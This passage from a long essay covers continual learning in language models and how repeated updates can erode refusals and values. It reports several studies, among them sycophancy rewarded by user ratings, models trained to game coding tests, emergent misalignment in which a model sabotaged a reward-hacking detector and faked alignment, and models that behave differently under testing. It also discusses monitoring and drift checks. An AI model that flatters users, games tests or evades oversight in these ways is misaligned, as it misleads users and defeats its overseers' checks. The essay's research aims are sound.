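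Another reader objects that businesses can't allow a developer to train on all their internal work. Notes also avoid this legal obstacle, because a business can keep them without sharing them. By contrast, a reader who publishes the documentation for his website expects each new generation of models to already know more of it, because developers train on public text. Shared retraining is most useful for knowledge that people are willing to publish, but a firm's most valuable knowledge is often private.

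### Learning a field that is new to the model

A model with a very long memory could look up anything that had ever happened at a firm. This would not make it good at an unfamiliar kind of work, which is what a person faces on the first day of a new job. One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* uses chess as an example. A language model can read the rules and play, but it can't become as good as the best human players by studying games and notes in its context. HunterJay replies that a model could write down its mistakes and play better the next time. That may be true, but the model could improve this way and still play far worse than a grandmaster.

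Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a thought experiment to try to explain why notes would fail. Under his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a language model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail.

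To produce one token, a language model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the ones before. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks a chain of new concepts like this has more steps than the layers can work through in one pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning doesn't help, in his view, because the model has to make sense of its own notes from scratch at every token, with the same weights as before. A student's brain changes as she spends weeks on the same textbooks, and the notes she writes at the end would have been little use to her at the start.

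Another participant in the discussion thinks this underrates written reasoning. Once a model has worked something out, it can write the result as a sentence that its early layers can take in quickly. RL could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when one fails. The participant concedes that this might be messy and very inefficient. He also doubts that automating AI research requires learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because so much easy work can still be done with existing concepts.

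Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes offers indirect evidence, such as developers' large spending on pretraining data and reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is truly new. These observations describe models available by early 2026. They also fit a milder claim, that models learn new concepts from context slowly and badly but that better models would do this better.

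The objection applies to notes, so it doesn't rule out retraining. Byrnes accepts that a program that gathered data and updated the weights in a loop might learn continually, though he leaves that question aside. If he is right about notes, a model that enters a new field needs weight updates, and the loop becomes more important. But self-distillation wouldn't help, because its teacher couldn't understand the textbook either. The developer would need another source of training material, such as exercises whose answers a program can check.

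### Which kinds of change needed new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, compares keeping notes with updating weights under the same rules. A model goes through a series of stages in a fixed order. After each stage, the method being tested updates the notes or the weights, and the model then takes the tests for every stage, including those it has not reached. The scores are used to calculate backward transfer, which measures forgetting, and forward transfer. Forward transfer is the model's score on a stage just before it trains on that stage, minus the original model's score, averaged over the later stages. If the original model scores 50% on the fourth stage and the model scores 56% after training on the first three, forward transfer for the fourth stage is 6 points.

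The comparison covers eight methods, mostly with Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE adds and deletes entries in a playbook. Four others train all the weights: supervised fine-tuning, a form of self-distillation, GRPO, and SDPO, which learns from comparisons between the model's better and worse answers. The last two compress material into a form the model can reuse. Cartridges trains a block of stored working memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, while In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes for each input. The four that train all the weights used 500 examples per stage and about 16 weight updates, which took at most an hour on eight GPUs. Training on this scale would fit easily into a daily schedule.

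| What changed between stages | Training all the weights | Changing only text |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next task |
| Facts on Wikipedia | GRPO learned some changes; results for SDPO were mixed | Largest gains, but the model lost unchanged facts |
| The year of company reports | Self-distillation did better on later years; GRPO did worse | Worse on later years |
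| The state of an email program | Three-step success rose from 0% to 40.0% | Three-step success rose from 32.4% to 46.5% |

The Wikipedia test used facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026, and a control set of facts that stayed the same. GEPA scored 0.24 out of 1 on the changed facts in the last stage, the highest of any method, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation seemed to do more harm, since its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

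Much of that harm came from the test, because many of the Wikipedia edits had changed only formatting or wording and contained no new fact to learn. When the researchers removed these edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, so even the best methods learned little.

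The paper's results don't show that small updates can't teach facts. The paper lists 500 training facts and 50 test facts separately for each stage. If the two sets don't overlap, a model could memorise every training fact without improving on the test. GEPA also had an advantage, because it chose its instructions by their score on the validation set that contained the changed facts. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on plenty of questions and answers about the events they tested, self-distillation taught it nearly all of those events.

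The company-reports experiment tested whether a model could learn a weak pattern over time. The model read annual reports filed from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. With self-distillation, its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and near the end of the series only one future year remained. If the 62% rests on that year alone, it means 31 correct answers out of 50, and random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that self-distillation found a lasting pattern.

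The email test comes closest to a job. The model had to create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a message, so later steps depended on earlier ones. ACE's playbook and supervised fine-tuning both helped at every task length, up to ten steps. The table can't show which was better, because the playbook was tested on a 32-billion-weight model and fine-tuning on an 8-billion-weight model that learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts. The playbook results do show that a model can get better at office work through written guidance alone.

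Notes did worst when one set of instructions had to serve several unrelated tasks. A workplace could avoid this by keeping separate files for separate jobs. The experiments also compared notes against weight updates, while the case for frequent retraining assumes they are used together. Tiwari and colleagues combined the two and found that this learned faster than RL alone.

A later experiment also supports using both. In November 2026, the business site Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology for training existing models on new events. The researchers invented elections, disasters and sports results for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already have been trained on them. One model wrote news articles about these events, with questions and right and wrong answers, and another model trained on this material.

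Llama 3.1 then answered 73.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best existing methods. Synapse did particularly well on questions that required connecting several events. But the updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. Looking these up in a database still worked better. This suggests training a model on how things relate and leaving prices, dates and measurements in text.

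### What people predicted for 2026

Most of the predictions came from people with a stake in the answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. By January 2026 his colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" that year. By contrast, Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in late 2025 that the inability to learn continually was a major bottleneck.

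Patel expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. In their exchange, he and Kokotajlo differed mainly on when AI would learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does. Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research before then.

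Some of the optimism rested on new kinds of network. Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and probably just made a model forget a little less. The model used to demonstrate it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't measure whether the model could learn new skills in real settings.

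Douglas's prediction looks wrong, though "satisfying" is vague enough that he could disagree. By early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights learn from each customer's use. Cursor and Taobao had updated shared models from live use, but only for particular products. A laboratory could also be training on its users' work between releases without saying so. Amodei gave no date, so his remark can't yet be judged.

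Better notes are also easy to mistake for what Douglas predicted. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* points out that the first version of the benchmark Continual Learning Bench tested saved conversations, summaries, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that changes weights. A record score on it could therefore come from a model with frozen weights and good notes. That might be good enough for many customers, but it would not answer Byrnes's objection.

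According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere claimed on 2 November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired a known fault in a small language model by directly changing some of its weights. The repair raised the small model's score on a maths test to six times its previous level. Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it edited, and correcting a fault is a different task from learning a job.

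Two weeks later, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a 27-billion-weight model had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received graded answers to practice problems, tried out changes and decided whether to submit them. In the eight main sessions reported, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier improvement.

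## How repeated updates can change a model's values and refusals

An update that makes a model better at processing invoices can also make it more willing to help with fraud. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, be honest and keep a consistent character, which is a large part of alignment. Later training can accidentally damage this behaviour, just as it can damage other abilities. New material can overwrite the safety training, a badly chosen reward can reinforce bad conduct, and a model can generalise broadly from a narrow set of examples.

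### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction datasets, making one pass through each. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got a 5, the score for the most harmful answers.

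| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. With every dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests in other categories.

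Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training the same way it forgets other abilities, or training it only on helpful answers may make it more helpful but less cautious. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts the first explanation and tries continual learning methods as a remedy.

Those two chat models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained several finished 3-billion-weight models on 60,000 further examples of chemistry teaching. The share of harmful requests on one benchmark that succeeded at least once in five tries rose from about 2% to between 20% and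 60%, depending on the model.

Throughout pretraining, some of these models were trained on comments about right and wrong, written from the point of view of the assistant they would become. The comments did not clearly protect the models' refusals. After the chemistry training, these models still chose the better action in moral dilemmas more often than the other models did, although the training made every model worse at this. Refusals may therefore be easier to remove than the preferences behind them, at least when those preferences are measured with multiple-choice dilemmas.

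Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training on ordinary harmless data did only modest damage to the three small models they tested. They argue that the harmfulness of the data matters less than how it changes the model's behaviour. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, and training them to answer these requests teaches them to help where they used to refuse. A model that can learn this as a narrow exception will still refuse harmful requests, but a model that can't may become more willing to answer everything.

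In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the original model refused over 90% of the harmless requests in each of two training sets. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the set that allowed a narrow exception, and 69% after training on the other. They ran each condition only once, but the difference is very large. This matters for live retraining because needless refusals annoy users, whose feedback would probably push a model to give up many of those refusals. Filters wouldn't help much because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples that weaken safety get past filters that look for toxic content.

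The training method also matters. Chen and colleagues found that RL on a model's own recent attempts largely preserved its safety behaviour. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on real conversations improved scores on standard alignment tests without harming other abilities. A loop like Cursor's should therefore do less damage than training a model to imitate fixed answers, as most of these experiments did.

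Lost refusals also seem fairly easy to restore. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that steers the model towards refusing, which would explain why refusals break easily and why they come back. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training (5% of the amount of new material), the success rate of harmful requests stayed at about 2%.

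Qi and colleagues had less success with the same remedy. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to around 20–22%, still far above the original 5.5%. Their examples came from a public dataset, whereas Minder and colleagues reused the material that had taught their models to refuse. Developers have their original safety data, so Minder and colleagues' newer result is probably the better guide to what they could achieve.

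### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When the reward favours bad behaviour, training reinforces that behaviour. The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

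OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, each combining many small changes. With the next update, it wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

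A made-up example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer wins as long as w is below 0.4. If two separate changes each add 0.25 to w, the candid answer still wins after either change alone, but the flattering answer wins after both.

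Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a small A/B test. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. The safety tests that could block a release covered mainly direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease.

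The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that pleased people too much would look like an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

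OpenAI published no measurements of the sycophancy and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI needed about two days of full use to recognise the fault. If it had been retraining every five hours, it would have released nine or ten more versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to an already sycophantic model.

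### Whether a trained character can resist a bad reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether earlier alignment training protects a model from rewards like these. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution, a written set of rules for its conduct. The rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming a test. They then applied RL that rewarded the model for breaking these rules.

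In one experiment, the models were trained in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On new tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during the same training did not reduce the cheating.

In the other experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests if they were phrased as maths problems.

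| Model | Seriously harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% (8% before training) | – |
| With character training | 60% | About the same as the original model |
| With character training and a continuing constitution reward | – | 65% |

Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. It also made the models more likely to justify harmful answers by reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The character-trained models reasoned this way before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

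The later RL also often weakened the models' preference for American companies, which was unrelated to the rewarded behaviour. This preference came from the constitution and gave the researchers an easy way to measure how well the models had learned it. Some effects of the character training remained, as the models still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that looked unlike the coding environments.

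These rewards were deliberately and consistently bad, whereas most rewards in a live service would favour good work. But Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions show that live training can also unintentionally reward bad behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rewards of this kind may be one factor in recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

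### Broad changes from narrow lessons

A model that learns to cheat at coding might also start behaving badly in other areas. Betley and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The original model almost never did this.

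*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the models trained on secure code, or on examples where the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational examples are more informative because the code was still insecure but nobody was deceived. The models apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write insecure code, and applied it to other subjects.

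Betley and colleagues wrote their training examples specifically for their experiment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether ordinary training could have the same effect. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks.

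Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged safety work, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

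This was closer to real training than the insecure code experiment, but the researchers had chosen vulnerable environments and told the model how to exploit them. Khursheed and colleagues cite later work by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which a related remedy failed. Documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. Narrow training can have broad effects, but nobody can yet reliably predict when.

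### What frequent updates add

All of this can happen to a model that its developer updates once a year. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning during deployment would make it more likely. The post is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so it helps to separate what people have observed from what they expect.

The post's first concern is that developers would have less control over the training data. Before a release, they can remove environments that reward misconduct and include enough alignment training to balance the rest, but data from use reflects whatever the model's work rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time. The GPT-4o update showed that users' ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, and the post cites an experiment in which a model learned to do a simulated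 student's homework without obvious signs of AI use. The claim that many ordinary jobs would have this effect is only a prediction.

Small changes might also build up. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its state after pretraining, before any safety training. If this is right, successive updates would mostly weaken safety training in the same way, and the damage would add up. In an extreme example given by Chan, somebody turned gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text. But Qi and colleagues found that training on the same harmless data more times didn't necessarily make a model more harmful, so the damage may level off. No published study appears to have followed refusals through hundreds of updates.

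A third concern is that a shared update spreads any mistake to every user. This happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out in two days. The post also describes a more speculative danger, that values could spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memories or training data. It argues that values that favor lasting influence would be especially likely to spread, because a copy with those values would have a reason to pass them on. So far this has happened only indirectly, through some chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other people's chats.

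The post argues that users might also feed a model harmful material a little at a time, though it reports no case of this. A company that offers fine-tuning can check a customer's whole dataset before training starts, but a model that learns from use would receive the same material in separate conversations, where it is harder to spot.

Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% by training it on only ten openly harmful examples. But those examples were all of the fine-tuning data, and they would have almost no weight in a batch of billions of tokens from many users. The danger is probably greater for an adapter trained on a single customer's data.

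Finally, a model might change its own values by thinking about them. Suppose it notices that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest and decides that helpfulness should come first. A frozen model loses that conclusion at the end of the chat, while a model that keeps learning could carry it into all its later work. Nobody has observed this in a deployed system. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a follow-up post, lists realistic experiments on such changes as future work.

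### Faster repairs

Frequent updates would also let developers correct a model's behaviour sooner. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that alignment can't be a single step, because laws and social norms change and people keep finding new faults. Repeating the whole alignment process each time is impractical, so developers need small corrections that preserve the good behaviour they have already tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that retraining a model on a fault soon after it appears could work better than adding another line to its instructions. The post adds that methods that teach skills quickly may not teach values equally well.

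Developers could automate some of this work. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents develop alignment training for ten common failings, such as sycophancy and deception. The agents improved safety scores while preserving the model's abilities, and their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A study from OpenAI suggests that RL can strengthen alignment when it rewards beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. RL therefore does not inherently threaten alignment, and developers could use further updates to remove faults that earlier ones spread.

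Restoring an earlier version is a simpler repair. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats the ability to undo an update and the ability to read what the system has learned as important properties of a safe system. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, which was easy partly because the fault had appeared in one large update, so the last good version was obvious. If a model became slightly more sycophantic in each of 200 updates, it would not be obvious which version to restore.

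### Alignment training in every cycle

Developers could also include some alignment training in each update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes a small amount of character training every day, before the updated model returns to service. It cites Jackson et al. (2026) for such a protocol. Cursor's account of its five-hour cycle also has a first author named Jackson, but it describes tests before each release and no character training.

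The proposal would require little extra training if the 5% of safety data that Minder and colleagues used is typical. The model would train on 3,000 old examples for every 60,000 new ones. Their result suggests that this would work well against forgetting.

Regular alignment training would probably work less well against a bad reward. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded good and bad conduct in the same training run, the rewards for good conduct slowed one kind of misconduct but did not reduce the other. If a model trains all day on user ratings that favour flattery, a short session of training in candour each evening may not be enough, and the developer would have to correct the reward itself. The alignment training would also have to resemble the model's real work. Anthropic's cheating model learned to behave in chats but continued to misbehave as an agent, so daily training on only chat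 prompts could leave a coding agent's faults in place and make them harder to see.

Studies of how well alignment training lasts have found mixed results. In one cited by Khursheed and colleagues, the effects of training a model not to scheme (secretly pursue other goals) weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning on ordinary skills. In another they cite, a small share of conflicting data erased the effects of alignment training given before the main post-training stage.

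No published experiment appears to have tested alignment training in every cycle over a long series of updates. Minder and colleagues added safety data to a single further training run, and Khursheed and colleagues mixed the two kinds of reward for at most 120 steps in their refusal experiment. A proper test would take one model through several hundred updates on varied work, with alignment training in every cycle, and compare it with a copy updated without alignment training. Some updates should contain a faulty reward, because some real updates will.

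Such a test should also vary the alignment examples. A developer who reused the same 3,000 examples in every five-hour cycle would train the model on them about 1,750 times a year. The model could memorize those answers and still comply with a harmful request that was worded differently.

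## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

A developer that includes alignment training in every update still has to check that the training worked. Developers usually do this by testing one finished version before release, which makes sense if people will use that version for months. If a new version replaces it five hours later, the developer has to repeat the tests, skip them, or find a reason to believe the old results still apply.

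### How test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes release testing in which a government safety institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer releases the same model. The post then describes CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and keeps learning from its users.

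After six months of retraining, the institute's report would no longer describe the model in use. CodeBot might have learned how to break into computers from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. It might also refuse less often, because many people who argue with a refusal are honest users trying to get work done, and a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually learns to give in. It could even have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

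CodeBot changes while it serves users, but a Composer checkpoint stays fixed. Test results for a checkpoint therefore apply exactly to the model users have, but only for about five hours, which is less time than thorough tests take. In a talk given in 2025 and again in February 2026, Chan argues that current evaluations also cost too much to run continually.

Frozen models with long memories pose a similar problem for testers. After months of work, an agent's notes may record a chain of events, each depending on earlier ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can't easily invent such a history before release. They could test deployed copies at intervals, but that would take far more resources than a single round of tests.

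### Losses too small to notice

Suppose each of the roughly 1,750 versions that a five-hour cycle produces in a year answers 1,000 test questions, and the first gets 95% of them right. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy by chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. If each update reduces the true accuracy by 0.05 points, the loss is a fourteenth of the standard error, and a comparison of neighbouring versions will almost never reveal it. After 100 updates, or three weeks, the model has lost 5 points.

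Using a bigger test is impractical. A developer would need about 3 million questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.05 points at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because most answers stay the same. If 2% of answers change between right and wrong, about 630,000 questions would be enough, but few subjects have that many good ones.

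A slow loss is much easier to detect by comparing the latest version with a much older one. After 100 updates, the loss is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so 1,000 questions are enough. Fitting a trend line to all the scores detects the loss sooner. If every version answers a fresh set of 1,000 questions, a steady decline reaches three standard errors after about 28 updates, or six days, when the model has lost only 1.4 points. A developer that keeps its old results can therefore find slow losses with little extra testing, provided it has been testing the affected skill.

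Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates would raise about 88 false alarms a year. With 20 such tests, all independent, 64% of harmless updates would fail at least one. The developer could demand stronger evidence before blocking a release, but real losses would go unnoticed for longer.

### Ruling out rare failures

Average scores are not much use for behaviour that should almost never happen, such as helping someone make a weapon. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs

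(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes about 30,000 trials without a single failure. Testing every version this way would take more than 52 million trials a year. If one trial does fail, the developer needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

This might be affordable for short chats. At an assumed 10 cents a trial, the tests would cost $3,000 per version and a little over $5 million a year. A trial of an agent working through a long task could easily cost $5 (also an assumption), or $150,000 per version and about $260 million a year. If the task takes eight hours, the trials can't finish before the next version is due, however many run in parallel.

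Even after 30,000 trials without a failure, a model could have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100 failures a day for a service that handles a million similar requests a day. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test, and people who want to misuse a model look for requests that its developer didn't think of.

Testing would take far less work if trials without failures on one version could count towards testing the next. To count them, the developer needs evidence that the two versions behave almost identically on the requests that matter.

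### Limits on drift

Drift is the accumulated difference between the current model and the last version the developer fully tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of that version, with automatic retesting if they exceed it. As with a KL penalty, the reference has to stay fixed, or small changes will add up without triggering a retest.

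KL divergence is an obvious way to measure the distance between a new version and the reference version, but an average over ordinary requests can hide a serious change. If the reference version complies with a certain kind of harmful request once in 10,000 times and the new version complies once in 100, the divergence of the new version from the old on those requests is about 0.036. If those requests make up one in 1,000 of the requests in the drift test, they add less than 0.00004 to the average, and a new habit of answering in bullet points could easily add more.

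A limit strict enough to guarantee safety would also rule out useful learning. By the same kind of bound that Luo and colleagues proved for forgetting, the failure rate can rise by at most

√(D / 2)

where D is the average divergence over a whole response. To guarantee a rise of no more than 1 in 10,000, D would have to stay below 0.00000002. Any update that taught the model something would probably exceed that.

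Drift limits are more useful as alarms. A developer could measure drift separately in areas such as coding, medical questions and harmful requests, set a limit for each, and run the full tests when the model crosses any of them. Useful learning also causes drift, so even a model that is learning well would regularly cross some limits, but the alarm would still catch a sudden change between scheduled tests. Nobody has established where the limits should be, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says no mature theory of drift bounds exists.

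### Staged release and update logs

Another precaution is to give each new version to a few users first. If a service handles a million tasks a day, 1% of its users supply about 420 tasks in an hour. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing among them, and somebody still has to recognise it. OpenAI took about two days of full use to recognise the sycophancy in GPT-4o. A longer trial would catch more faults, but it would slow the retraining loop and limit the supply of on-policy data, since only 1% of users would be reacting to the newest model.

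When a fault gets through, good records make it easier to repair. A useful log would include each version's weights and test results, along with the data and reward that produced it. At about two terabytes per version, a year of Composer-sized checkpoints would need roughly 3.5 petabytes of storage, which a large company could afford. If one of the last 200 updates introduced a fault, the developer could find it in eight tests by testing the middle version to see which half contains the bad update, then repeating the process on that half. This search wouldn't work if every update had made the model slightly worse. Keeping the training data may also conflict with users' requests to delete it.

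A log records what went into an update, but not what the model learned from it. Written memory is easier to investigate. In one test in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), researchers froze an agent's stored knowledge after the 30th of 40 database tasks. To find out whether an entry did harm, they ran later tasks with and without it, repeating each comparison five times. Nobody can reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights in this way.

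### Hidden tests and checks inside the model

Test results become less reliable when a developer uses the same questions repeatedly. Chan warns that a model may overfit to evaluations that run continually, particularly if the results feed back into its training. This can happen even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good candidates and releases the one that scores highest on a 1,000-question test. On average, the winner's score will be about one percentage point higher than its true accuracy, just by luck.

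Hidden questions that the developer uses only once would solve this problem, but a five-hour retraining loop would use up 1.75 million of them a year. Testing every version on a reusable set, and adding a test on fresh questions every few weeks, would be more practical. An independent organisation could write and hold the fresh questions, though it would need access to the model every few weeks.

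Past incidents can also supply tests. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, and the system caught considerably more of the misbehavior. A developer could replay such tasks on every new version at little expense, but the tests would only catch faults that somebody had already seen.

Chan also suggests tests that need no answer key, because they check whether a model behaves consistently. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since the last test. A chatbot that refuses a request in English should also refuse it in French, although a chatbot that has stopped refusing in both languages would pass this test too.

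Looking inside the network might give an earlier warning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every update, perhaps before the model's behaviour had visibly changed. But current methods describe a network at one moment, and researchers don't yet have good ways to follow a feature through thousands of updates, during which it may move to different weights or stop controlling the behaviour.

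Classifiers that read a model's internal activity while people use it are closer to practical. They monitor the current version, so their results don't go out of date the way a release test's do. Chan reports that such classifiers perform about as well as language models that read the text, at a fraction of the cost. But nobody had applied them to continual learning when she gave the talk, and she thought they probably wouldn't be enough. An update could also change the internal activity that a classifier learned to read, so the developer would have to keep testing the classifier too.

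A developer could test the learning process itself by putting copies of a model through months of simulated use. In Kongsilp's simulated shopping lives, models with the same kind of judge ended up very far apart, so the developer would probably need many runs, including some with hostile users. Even then, real users might teach the model something the simulated users did not.

### Releasing snapshots of a private learner

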